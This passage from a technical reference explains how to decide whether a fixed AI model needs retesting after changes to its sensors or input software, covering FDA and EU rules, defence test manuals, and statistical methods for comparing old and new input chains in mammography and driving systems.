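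A manufacturer can also get some of these changes approved in advance by submitting an optional *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission. The legal basis is a statute, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022.

For AI devices, the FDA explains how to write one in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is guidance and not binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that this August 2025 edition includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The FDA recommends three parts:

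1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the manufacturer expects after it.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data, the tests, the criteria for passing and the steps for releasing the change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives examples of changes that may suit a plan, such as "different makes, models, or versions" of an imaging system, a new way of normalising the data, other compatible hardware and an updated operating system. A plan is only for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, so the FDA evidently accepts that a new input device can require a new submission even if the model stays the same.

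Suppose a company sells an AI product for mammograms from two scanner models and wants to add a third. The description would name the third scanner and its software versions. The protocol might require that sensitivity on its images drop by no more than 2 percentage points and that the recall rate stay within 1 point of its previous value. The impact assessment would cover the risk that the decision threshold no longer fits. If the product passes, the company can support the new scanner without asking the FDA again.

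If sensitivity is 4 points lower, the company can't release the change under the plan. It can drop the change or make a new submission. The FDA warns that deviating from an authorised plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded". Selling such a device is illegal and can lead to seizure or an injunction.

A plan also has to be specific. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each linked to its own performance test. "Support for future scanner software" would probably not qualify, because nobody can design a suitable test for unknown changes to the image. The manufacturer should explain whether a change will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals. If a US product used separate thresholds for two scanner software versions, as the AI in Grampian did, the plan would probably have to justify this as a local change.

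The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, describes an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and comes with an imaging drug. Its plan allowed retraining to speed up detection if sensitivity and specificity stayed above a set level. A retrained version processed images 20% faster with statistically equivalent performance, so it needed no new submission. A version for use with a different dose of the drug did need one, because the plan didn't cover the dose and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The dose presumably affects how brightly the tissue appears in the image, though it isn't part of the model's weights.

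These duties fall on the manufacturer of the device that changes, which leaves a problem when one company's scanner supplies images to another company's AI. If the scanner manufacturer releases an update, it has to assess the effect on its own scanner. The AI manufacturer has changed nothing, and the hospital that installs the update is normally a user, not a manufacturer. It is therefore possible for all three to follow the rules without anyone testing the new combination. (This follows from how the duties are divided, not from a ruling by the FDA.)

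A hospital can reduce the risk through contracts in which the scanner manufacturer agrees to announce updates and the AI manufacturer agrees to confirm in writing which versions it has tested. The product's labelling should also help, since the FDA recommends that it describe the inputs and validation requirements of changes made under a plan.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

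Once these duties apply, a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements, after every *substantial modification*. Article 96 obliges the European Commission to issue guidelines on this term but sets no deadline for them; the article's deadline of 1 August 2027 applies only to guidelines on the overlap with product safety law. The Commission had not yet issued the guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, when the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) published its study *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

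A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider is usually the company that sells the system, and the requirements include accuracy and robustness.

The definition covers changes to an AI system, not only to its model, so a change can count even if the weights stay the same. If a company sells a robot complete with cameras, a new camera is clearly a change to the system. The answer is less clear for software that reads images from another company's scanner. On a narrow reading, a scanner update changes the software's surroundings but not the AI system. However, the EU AI Act defines the intended purpose to include the conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the instructions list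 scanner software 1.7 and a hospital installs 1.8, the hospital may have altered the intended purpose. The Commission's guidelines could settle the question.

CERRE illustrates a similar difficulty with a hospital where several AI systems pass results to one another. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another, on the ward, uses this estimate to decide how readily to alert staff if the patient's condition worsens. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Judged alone, this update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system may now receive estimates outside the range used to validate it, and its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

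Suppose the ward system applies tight alarm limits to patients with an estimated risk of at least 10%. The update corrects one elderly patient's estimate from 12% to 8%, so the system applies looser limits and alerts staff later. If its developers chose the 10% boundary when estimates for elderly patients were too high, the more accurate estimates make the system less safe for these patients. CERRE leaves open who would be responsible for such a combination.

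Responsibility is clearer if a hospital or another third party makes a substantial modification. That party then becomes the provider and must carry out the new conformity assessment. The original provider must help by supplying information and technical access. CERRE points out, though, that the Act doesn't seem to require the third party to tell the original provider about the modification, so the company that knows the model best may not hear of it.

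Even a new decision threshold may need assessment before use. In another of CERRE's examples, a personnel department uses settings provided by the vendor to lower the score that job applicants need. The risk may change even though the code and training data stay the same, and CERRE treats this as a grey area. A hospital that raises a threshold to correct for new scanner software is in a similar position.

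A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by planning for changes in the first assessment. If it tests and documents five scanner models then, a customer's later move between them is a foreseen change. The provider pays more at first, but its customers are less likely to need a reassessment. The Act has a separate exemption for planned changes in systems that keep learning. A fixed model doesn't learn during use, so its provider has to rely on the general definition.

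Until the guidelines appear, the Commission's non-binding *Blue Guide* (2022) on EU product rules offers some help. CERRE reduces the guide's test to the rule of thumb that a modification is substantial if it calls for new safeguards, either because the first risk assessment didn't cover it or because it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests of aspects that the change doesn't affect. A company that installs a new camera could therefore reuse its earlier tests of the user interface but not those of detection.

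### Military systems and road vehicles

The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, is binding within the department. It requires every test strategy to include the performance measures that testers will need to evaluate again as the system evolves. Its examples of such evolution are "new sensors, new data, new data feed integration", so the requirement explicitly covers changes outside the model's weights.

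The manual leaves each programme to decide exactly which changes need assessment, but the programme manager must set criteria in advance for when a system in service needs new tests. The strategy must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. Test organisations must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. The manual concentrates on supervised learning and doesn't apply to generative AI.

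Test plans must also satisfy Directive 3000.09 where it applies. This binding directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires renewed testing of changes made after a system's first operational test, to ensure that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, explains why earlier results may not carry over to a changed system. It is hard to generalise from a particular test because models can be sensitive to small changes in input and the configuration of the systems under test normally changes quickly.

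For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a voluntary specification on the safety of AI. UN Regulation No. 156 is binding in the countries that apply it, and requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects any system that an authority has approved. This duty applies to new fusion software as much as to new neural network weights. But the regulation covers only software, so it doesn't require an assessment when a workshop replaces a camera without updating any software.

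### A procedure for sorting changes

None of these rules specifies how much testing a particular change needs. The following four-question procedure is this reference's own synthesis, not a legal test.

1. Does the model receive identical input on replay? If every value is the same, the operator can record the change and release it. This shortcut works only if the change can't affect the sensor, the timing or the software that runs the model.

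2. Does the change alter units, geometry or timing? If it does, the operator should find every component that uses the affected value and check the result against something known, such as an object at a measured distance. This comes before any statistical test, because a wrong unit or focal length can make every output wrong in the same direction.

3. Does the new configuration lie within what someone has validated with this model and this threshold? If it does, a short check on stored or newly recorded cases may be enough. If it doesn't, the operator needs a comparison of the old and the new system on cases with known answers.

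4. How severe is an error, and can anyone reverse it? The answer determines how many cases the comparison needs, how large a loss is acceptable and whether the change can start on one device.

The third question is whether the components were tested in combination. If a supplier has tested three scanner models, each with a different version of the scanner software, and four versions are in use, it has tested 3 of the 12 possible combinations. A hospital could have a scanner model and a software version that both appear in the supplier's report but were never tested together.

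A supplier's statement that a device is "compatible" isn't enough to skip assessment either, because it may mean only that the software can open the files. Sentinel-2 images with the new offset opened normally in old software, which then calculated the vegetation index incorrectly.

For the fourth question, a rough estimate of the number of people affected is often useful:

affected cases = cases per day × share of decisions that change × days until someone stops it

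Suppose five mammography units each screen 40 women a day, and an update raises the AI's recall rate from 10% to 30%. If the hospital updates all five units and needs five days to notice and respond, the AI recalls about 200 × 0.2 × 5 = 200 additional women. If the hospital updates one unit first and watches it closely enough to respond in two days, the number is 40 × 0.2 × 2 = 16.

Many of these errors are reversible because a radiologist can recheck the images before anyone contacts the woman. A missed cancer is partly reversible if the hospital keeps the images and learns of the problem within weeks. A collision isn't reversible, so a small trial of a driving system on public roads is a much weaker safeguard than a small trial of a screening service with human readers.

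The table applies the first three questions to six common changes. The last column assumes that an error could cause moderate harm.

| Change | Identical on replay? | Units, geometry or timing | Within what someone validated? | Usual work before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library patch | Often, and easy to check | Altered only by mistake | Yes, if the input is identical | Record it; if values differ, count the changed decisions on stored cases |
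| Firmware update | Replay can't show changes made before the device saves the data | Timing may change | Only if someone tested this version with this model | Comparison on one device, then gradual release |
| Same-model replacement | Needs new recordings | Position and calibration may change | Usually, if the firmware also matches | Calibration, a test target and a few ordinary cases |
| New lens | Needs new recordings | Geometry changes | Only if someone tested this lens | New calibration and a comparison on new recordings |
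| New sensor model | Needs new recordings | Often all three | Rarely | Full comparison, with results for each type of case |
| New fusion algorithm | Rarely, but replay can measure the difference | Alignment and timing may change | Rarely | Full comparison, including tests with each sensor missing |

The name of a change, such as "library patch", is a poor guide to whether it needs assessment. A patch that fixes a security hole in a network function will probably leave every pixel the same, but another patch may also replace the JPEG decoder. In *SysNoise*, a decoder change lowered one small neural network's accuracy by about 2 points. Release notes may not mention the new decoder, but replaying stored images would reveal any change in pixel values. If the values differ, the operator has to move on to the other questions, even if the supplier calls the patch minor.

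A firmware update can be harder to judge than a replacement of the whole sensor. The device looks the same and keeps its model number, so staff may not think of it as a new input source. If the device saves its unprocessed readings and the supplier can run both firmware versions on a computer, the same readings can be replayed through each version and the model's outputs compared. A buyer could ask for access to the readings and for these runs when negotiating the contract, because the supplier has little reason to provide them later.

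Replacing a broken sensor with another of the same model is usually low-risk, but the spare may come with newer firmware or its own calibration file. The developers may also have trained the AI model on data from older sensors that had already lost sensitivity. The operator should therefore compare the spare with the sensors that collected the training data, as well as with its own specifications.

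The second question matters most for a new lens. A new calibration file helps only the components that read it, so any network that learned to estimate distance from images taken through the old lens needs a test with the new one. If the network fails, the operator may have to reject the lens.

A new sensor model usually requires the most new data. The overall score isn't enough to approve the change, because Tanaka and colleagues found that almost all of a detector's loss on another vehicle came from buses. The operator can do much less work if the supplier has already tested the same sensor with the same model in similar conditions, but should still confirm the threshold locally.

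When the fusion algorithm changes, the operator first has to check whether the model's weights have changed too. If the new algorithm only changes how a program combines two lists of detected objects, both detectors keep their weights. If it merges features inside a network, the supplier has probably retrained parts of that network, which makes it a new model. The operator then has to validate the whole model, however similar the sensors are.

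The legal requirement to assess a change may differ from the technical need. In the US, a medical device manufacturer normally only has to document a patch that leaves the input identical, while a new sensor model may require a submission unless an authorised plan covers it. In the EU, the same new sensor could be a foreseen change for one provider and a substantial modification for another, depending on what each included in its first assessment.

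### Urgent repairs and approval in advance

People who keep equipment running may object that assessing every change takes too long. A hospital may need to fix a security hole the same day it is found. If a mammography unit that screens 40 women a day is out of service for a week, about 200 women have to wait for their examination. CERRE raises the related concern that if the Commission interprets "substantial modification" in the EU's rules too broadly, companies may avoid improving their systems for fear of new obligations.

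Several CERRE corporate members with an interest in lighter rules, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the series in which the study appears, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The concern is still reasonable, because a delayed repair can harm people as much as a bad update.

The effort can vary with the change, though. Automatically replaying a few thousand stored images may take minutes, so it need not delay a patch. Operators can assess other changes before they are needed. For example, a fleet operator can test a second camera model while the first is still available, then keep it as an approved spare. Testing early also allows paired capture for comparison, which is impossible once the old camera has broken down.

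If a security patch is urgent and its effect on the images is unknown, the hospital can install it at once and approve the AI separately. It relies on human readers for a few days and lets the AI run without affecting anyone's care until someone has checked its results. This takes staff time, but it closes the security hole without exposing patients to an untested combination of patch and AI. Returning to the old software, the usual emergency plan for a failed update, would reopen the hole.

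Not every system has such a substitute. If a driverless car needs a security patch that affects its sensors, the operator may have to keep the car parked or put a safety driver in it until the tests are complete. The decision then depends on whether the security hole is more dangerous than the untested change, and the operator may have little evidence about either.

Approval in advance also requires information that operators often lack. A maintenance contract may allow "minor image improvements", but an AI supplier can't test these without knowing what they are. Even the published Grampian study couldn't determine exactly how the upgrade had changed the images. A useful agreement would require the scanner manufacturer to supply sample images from the new version before its release.

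Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose an AI recalls 10% of women, its scores follow a normal distribution, and the hospital accepts any update that raises them by no more than 0.03 standard deviations. One update at that limit raises the recall rate to about 10.5%. Ten raise it to about 16%, although each passed when the hospital compared it with the previous version. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to the compliance burden. An operator can get much of the same protection by comparing each new version with the configuration from the last full validation.

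## Testing the changed system against the old one

A full comparison measures how the fixed model's decisions differ between the old and new input chains. The operator then has to judge whether the difference is acceptable. The strength of the evidence depends largely on whether the old chain still works and whether anyone kept its raw data.

### Five ways to compare

| Design | What the operator does | What it can show | Main weakness |
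|---|---|---|---|
| Paired capture | Records the same cases through both chains | The effect of the whole change on each case | Needs both sensors at the same time |
| Replay | Runs stored raw data through both versions of the software | The effect of new software on each case | Misses any change that acts before the data reach storage |
| Simulated change | Alters old inputs to imitate the new chain | Which kinds of change the model tolerates | The real change may look different |
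| Before and after | Compares results from before the change with later ones | The change plus everything else that happened meanwhile | Different cases |
| Parallel running | Runs the new chain beside the old one without acting on its output | Behaviour on current cases, including delays and unreadable files | Correct answers may arrive months later |

Paired capture works on a large scale in pathology because slides last for years. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, covers 287 slides scanned on five scanners and 503 scanned on two. For each pair of scanners, the researchers plan to report the share of slides on which the AI's predictions differ.

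Such a figure needs a baseline because some decisions flip even when the system hasn't changed, as they did with the repeated photos from one phone. If 3% of decisions flip between two recordings from the old system and 8% flip between an old recording and a new one, the change accounts for only about 5 points. *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade* had this baseline, since the volunteers had repeated scans both before and after the upgrade. Most brain measurements were consistent within each system, but the measured volumes of some deep brain regions rose by up to 8.5% across the upgrade. Healthy brains don't grow that much in the few months between scans, so the upgrade almost certainly caused the increase.

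Replay can test many settings on few patients. *How scan parameter choice affects deep learning-based coronary artery disease assessment* describes a study that turned raw CT data from 24 patients into images with 16 settings, then gave them to a commercial lung nodule detector. Image filter, noise removal strength and reconstruction type all affected the detector's sensitivity. The patients needed no extra radiation, but the 384 sets of images come from only 24 people, so the results may not hold for unusual patients.

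In medicine, running an AI without acting on its output is called a *silent trial*. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) see the lack of local evidence of performance and safety as a major gap in current practice, and a silent trial is one way to collect that evidence. Kelly and colleagues used one to discover that their thresholds didn't fit current mammograms. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025, but it reports wide variation in practice and no formal guidelines. A supplier's claim to have completed a silent trial therefore means little without the results and an account of how the supplier measured them.

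### Patients, seasons and routes

Before-and-after data are the easiest to get, but also the most easily misread. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night with either of two cameras. An engineer tests the old camera in June, when a fifth of the driving is in the dark, and the new one in December, when half of it is. The old camera scores 92% and the new one 87.5%, a 4.5-point difference caused entirely by the extra night driving.

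The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the new camera finds 5 points fewer pedestrians both by day and at night, but the engineer tests the old camera in December and the new one in June. The loss almost disappears because the scores are 87.5% and 87%. Comparing day with day and night with night exposes both errors, if someone recorded the light conditions. A change of route can mislead in the same way, for example if the new camera's test includes more motorway.

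*Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia* describes a study of a hereditary nerve disease that shrinks the cerebellum, a part of the brain. The hospital upgraded its scanner during the study. In participants whose two scans came from the same scanner, the cerebellum lost 0.7% of its volume a year. In those scanned once before the upgrade and once after it, the volume apparently rose by 1.3%. The upgrade therefore added about 2% to the measured volume. Estimating its effect from the second group alone would have given only 1.3%, because a year of shrinkage had offset about a third of it.

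A comparison group can separate the two effects. *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis* used healthy people, scanned before and after the change, to estimate the scanner's share of the apparent change in patients. An operator with several devices can use the ones that haven't changed yet:

effect = (later − earlier on the changed device) − (later − earlier on the others)

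If the recall rate rises from 10% to 16% on an upgraded mammography unit and from 10% to 12% on the others, the upgrade accounts for about 4 points of the increase. This estimate assumes that all the units would have followed the same trend without the upgrade. That assumption fails if the upgraded unit also starts to serve a different clinic.

Without such a group, the operator has to infer the cause from the data. Disease frequency can vary with the season or how a hospital selects its cases, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes. The method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* does worse when disease frequency and equipment change together. With 1,000 images, it recognised every such combined change in the retinal data, but only 79% in mammograms and 77% in one set of chest X-rays.

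### What to measure

The operator should measure sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, because a single overall score can hide a loss in either one. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, a different CT image filter changed how often the AI correctly flagged a scan for follow-up, but not how often it correctly cleared one. The share of important nodules it detected also did not change significantly, so an operator who counted only detected nodules would have approved the new filter. But the filter changed how the AI classified nodule types, which can affect a patient's follow-up.

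The flip rate is more informative if the operator splits it by direction. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which covers model updates, defines the *negative flip rate* as the share of all cases that go from right to wrong. The same measure works when the input chain changes instead of the model. An expert should also look at these cases individually, since *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that they can include cases the old model was confident about as well as borderline ones.

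Score calibration matters wherever a person or another program uses the score itself. If 10% of patients with scores near 0.10 had the disease under the old chain and only 5% do under the new one, the score now overstates their risk. The operator can check this by grouping cases by score and comparing each group's average score with its actual disease rate.

### A test on 2,000 paired cases

Suppose a hospital replays 2,000 cases with known answers through the old and the new processing software.

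| | New chain right | New chain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old chain right | 1,730 | 90 |
| Old chain wrong | 70 | 110 |

Accuracy falls from 91.0% to 90.0%, and 160 cases, or 8%, change between right and wrong. The negative flip rate is 4.5%.

*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the loss. It ignores the 1,840 cases in which both chains are right or both are wrong, because they don't favour either chain. If the chains were equally good, each of the other 160 cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b cases going from right to wrong and c going from wrong to right,

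χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 70)² / 160 = 2.5

The p-value is about 0.11, meaning that two chains that perform equally well would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. The loss isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

(The test has several versions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend this one or a "mid-p" version, and advise against the traditional exact test because it is too cautious. In one of their examples, with 21 children, this version gives p = 0.034 and the exact test 0.070. When the purpose is to find harm, an overly cautious test makes a real loss easier to miss.)

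The hospital still can't conclude that the new software is as good as the old. For that it needs the range of losses that fit the data. Let d be the change in accuracy, f the share of cases that change between right and wrong, and n the number of cases. With the variance formula that Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025) give in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, the 95% interval is

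d ± 1.96 × √((f − d²) / n) = −0.010 ± 1.96 × √((0.08 − 0.0001) / 2,000)

or from −2.2 to +0.2 points. The new software may be slightly better, or it may be more than 2 points worse.

A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest acceptable loss, set before the test. If the margin is 2 points, the new software passes only if the whole interval lies above −2. The interval extends down to −2.2, so the change fails. Hengelbrock and colleagues use a more lenient 90% interval, but the change would also fail with that interval, which would extend down to −2.04.

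The next table shows what happens if the proportions stay the same and only the number of cases changes.

| Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p-value | 95% interval, in points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 7 | 0.62 | −4.9 to +2.9 | Fails |
| 2,000 | 90 | 70 | 0.11 | −2.2 to +0.2 | Fails |
| 20,000 | 900 | 700 | Below 0.001 | −1.4 to −0.6 | Passes |

If a change were approved whenever its loss was not statistically significant, the hospital could get almost any change approved by testing very few cases. The loss in the largest test is highly significant, but only that test supports approval, because it shows that the loss is almost certainly smaller than 2 points.

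All these calculations assume independent cases. Two thousand video frames from one drive contain far less information than 2,000 separate scenes, so the true interval would be much wider.

### Choosing the margin and the number of cases

The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would cause. If five mammography units each screen 40 women a day, 250 days a year, they screen about 50,000 women a year. At Grampian's rate of screen-detected cancers, about 400 of these women have cancer, so a loss of 2 percentage points in sensitivity means about 8 more missed cancers a year. Whoever approves the margin should know that number and the benefit of the change, because a security patch may justify some loss but a slightly sharper picture probably doesn't.

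Researchers don't always set margins this carefully. *75% radiation dose reduction using deep learning reconstruction on low-dose chest CT* lists as a limitation that its margin for nodule detection was chosen "empirically". *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* is a better example of a rule fixed in advance. Its slide scanners would pass if the lower end of the 95% interval for agreement was at least 85%. Agreement between systems was 96.3%, and the lower end of the interval was 94.9%.

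The number of cases depends on the margin m, the share f of cases that change between right and wrong, and the true loss L that the operator expects:

n ≈ 7.85 × f / (m − L)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of passing with a 95% interval. With f = 0.08, a margin of 2 points and no true loss, the test needs about 1,570 cases. With a true loss of 1 point it needs about 6,300, so the hospital's 2,000 cases were too few for a change that lowers accuracy by 1 point. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a study that needed 507 pairs for a margin of 5 points, with 20% of pairs changing and the more lenient interval.

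Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, so for sensitivity these numbers count only those people. At Grampian's rate, a service would have to screen about 195,000 women to get 1,570 screen-detected cancers. Replay avoids the wait for new cases because a hospital can select stored images of known cancers, but it can't use that selection to estimate the recall rate.

Some pairs may also be incomplete because the new software can't read a file. Hengelbrock and colleagues show how to include incomplete pairs, but their method assumes that whether a result is missing doesn't depend on the outcome. Unreadable images are often the difficult ones, so counting each one as an error of the new chain is safer.

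### A loss that the average hides

In the hospital's test, suppose that 200 of the 2,000 cases are images of very dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see.

| Group | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dense breasts | 200 | 38 | 8 | −15.0 points |
| All others | 1,800 | 52 | 62 | +0.6 points |
| Together | 2,000 | 90 | 70 | −1.0 point |

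The new software is slightly better for most women but much worse for one in ten. McNemar's test gives χ² = 19.6 for the smaller group, far beyond what chance would explain, although the result for all cases together isn't significant. With more cases, the average result might even have met the margin, and the software could have been approved despite a serious loss for these women.

The operator should choose the groups in advance, because a search through hundreds of possible groups will find some apparent losses by chance. Good candidates are groups the change could plausibly affect, such as small or distant objects when the new images are less sharp. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, the best method of reconstructing very low-dose CT images gave high detection rates, but small nodules remained a problem.

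Rare groups often contain too few cases to test. The study of reduced CT doses included only four subsolid nodules, which look hazy on CT. Even if a system finds all four, its true miss rate could be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. The operator then has to collect more such cases or keep a human check for that group.

### When the system acts on its own output

A driving model's mistake changes how the car moves and therefore what its camera records next, whereas a screening AI's mistake on one woman's image doesn't affect the next woman's image. A test on recorded data, called an *open-loop* test, leaves out the effect of the model's actions on its later inputs. A *closed-loop* test includes it by letting the system act and then giving it the inputs that result.

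Suppose a new camera makes a car travelling at 20 km/h point 1 degree too far to the right. If the model doesn't correct the error on the road, the car drifts about 10 cm a second and is almost 1 m off course after 10 seconds. The camera then shows a view from the kerb, which may be missing from the training data. A test on a recording misses this drift because each new frame comes from the original, correct drive, so the error never exceeds 1 degree. Parallel running also misses it, because the old chain is still driving the car.

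*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for different driving models. A strong negative rank correlation between a model's simulator score and the distance from its planned path to a human driver's path would mean that a small distance predicts good driving. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 for seven models, but the values it prints give about −0.14, and neither is clearly different from zero. A score based on safety and progress predicted simulator results much better, with a correlation of 0.90 for eight models. However, one very cautious model ranked third on that score and fifth in the simulator, apparently because the simulator penalised slow driving. Because the paper compares different models, its results are only indirect evidence about a fixed model with a new camera.

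In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested two fixed systems on a real car with 41 perturbations of camera images and 31 of LiDAR data, including compression, blur, snow and missing beams. One system is a neural network that steers directly from camera images. The other groups LiDAR points to find obstacles, then plans a path around them.

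The researchers first applied each perturbation to a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds. They then replayed data on the car's own computers and excluded perturbations that took too long to compute, which for the camera meant more than 33 milliseconds per image. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while the Volkswagen Passat drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and three curves. Each drive began with the strongest version of a perturbation, and the researchers tried weaker versions only if the car failed.

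The offline camera measure was the mean squared difference in steering-wheel angle, in radians, between altered and original images. It averaged more than 1.0 for only eight perturbations. The main LiDAR measure was the share of the original detections that remained, and 14 of the 31 perturbations removed at most 10% of them. The table lists perturbations similar to changes in an input chain.

| Perturbation | Average offline result | On the street |
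|---|---|---|
| Camera: histogram equalisation, which spreads out brightness levels | Error 0.65 | Finished at the highest severity, with very jittery steering |
| Camera: JPEG compression | Error 0.35 | Steered too sharply at the three highest of five severities |
| Camera: pixelation | Error 0.10 | Steered too sharply at the highest severity |
| Camera: white balance | Error 0.01 | Finished at the highest severity |
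| LiDAR: random removal of points | 74% of detections kept | Finished at the highest severity |
| LiDAR: fewer beams | 75% kept | Collided at two of three severities |
| LiDAR: impulse noise | 96% kept | Failed at all three severities |

Offline results predicted failures only moderately well. The rank correlation with failure rate was 0.56 for the camera's offline error and 0.40 for the LiDAR's lost detections. None of the five worst camera cases offline was among the five worst on the street, and the two LiDAR lists shared only two cases.

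An average over the recording can hide brief, large errors. In the worst case, JPEG compression changed the steering command by almost half a turn of the wheel. In the LiDAR system, parked cars sometimes disappeared from the detections for a few frames, which may have been enough to disturb the planner.

The study is good evidence that an offline test can miss dangerous changes, but the exact correlations are less reliable. The 119 drives covered about as many combinations of perturbation and severity, so most combinations apparently got only one drive, and chance may have decided some outcomes. Each combination was scored only as pass or fail, so many tie for worst, and the top-five comparison is rather arbitrary. All the drives used one car and one street, and the camera model had trained on that street.

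When a fixed driving model gets a new sensor, the offline test is still useful for rejecting bad changes with little effort. Approval also requires closed-loop tests, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also recommends for claims about driving models. The closed-loop tests should repeat each situation several times and vary when the disturbance begins, since LIBERO-MAX found that the timing of a camera move changes the result.

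### Releasing the change in stages

Even a good test leaves out some real conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that the behavior of many AI models with noisy or faulty sensors is poorly understood, and supports monitoring the models in operation. The operator can limit the remaining risk by changing a few units first, with a written rule for when to stop the rollout.

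For example, a hospital could update one of its five mammography units first and stop the rollout if the AI recalls 58 or more of the first 400 women. At the normal recall rate of 10%, 40 recalls are expected, and this rule would stop a harmless update less than 1% of the time. It would almost certainly catch a doubling of the rate to 20%, but it would catch a rise to 13% only about one time in five. Screening 400 women takes two weeks, so the hospital should also set a daily limit on recalls to catch a severe failure sooner.

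This stage can't show whether the AI misses more cancers, because only about three of the 400 women would have a screen-detected cancer. The hospital has to establish sensitivity beforehand, with paired cases. Collisions are also too rare in a small fleet of cars to rely on alone, so the fleet's stopping rule should include more common warning signs, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking over.

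The rule should name who can stop the release and which configuration to restore, including the software, threshold and calibration files. If a Grampian unit had returned to version 1.7 but kept the threshold of 0.4319 meant for version 1.8, the AI would have recalled too few women. Rehearsing the rollback on one unit would reveal such a mistake before an emergency.

Sometimes the operator cannot return to the old system because a supplier has removed the old sensor or replaced parts inside it. The fallback then has to work without the AI, as a second human reader would, and the operator should arrange it before the change.

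Paired capture also becomes impossible once the old sensor is gone. *Estimating the effect of a scanner upgrade on measures of grey matter* advises researchers to prepare for an upgrade, for example by planning repeated scans before and after it. In *Whole brain and deep gray matter atrophy detection over 5 years*, the hospital decided to upgrade the scanner during the study, and the researchers scanned only three people both before and after the upgrade. If an AI's decisions had agreed for all three, its true flip rate could still have been as high as 63%. With 300 cases and no flips, that limit would be 1%.

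## Correcting for a change without retraining

If a changed system fails its test, the operator can sometimes correct for the change without altering the weights of the model M. Let x be the input from the new chain. A correction at the input replaces M(x) with M(g(x)), where g makes x resemble input from the old chain. A correction at the output replaces M(x) with h(M(x)), where h adjusts the score. Some methods instead change values inside M that aren't weights.

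| Where it acts | Correction | What the operator needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Undo a known change | The exact change, and for a moved camera the distance of everything in view | Part of the old view is missing |
| Input | Learn a conversion from paired samples | Samples recorded with both sensors | New cases differ from those samples |
| Input | Match brightness distributions | Unpaired images from both chains | It removes real differences between cases |
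| Input | Estimate a new calibration automatically | Ordinary recordings | The estimate is worse than the old file |
| Inside the model | Replace patterns left over from the old sensors | Access to the model's internals and both calibrations | Each model design needs its own correction |
| Output | Reset the threshold or rescale the scores | A few hundred unlabelled cases | Disease frequency has changed, or the ranking is worse |

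### Undoing a known change

The easiest change to correct is one with an exact formula, such as the Sentinel-2 offset, which software can subtract. A new lens is nearly as easy. In the earlier example, increasing the focal length from 1,000 to 1,200 pixels made a car 50 m away 36 pixels high instead of 30. Shrinking the image to 1,000 / 1,200 of its size makes the car 30 pixels high again, so a network trained to estimate distance with the old lens should again place it at 50 m. However, an image 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to 1,600, which leaves a blank strip of 160 pixels on each side, covering areas outside the new lens's field of view.

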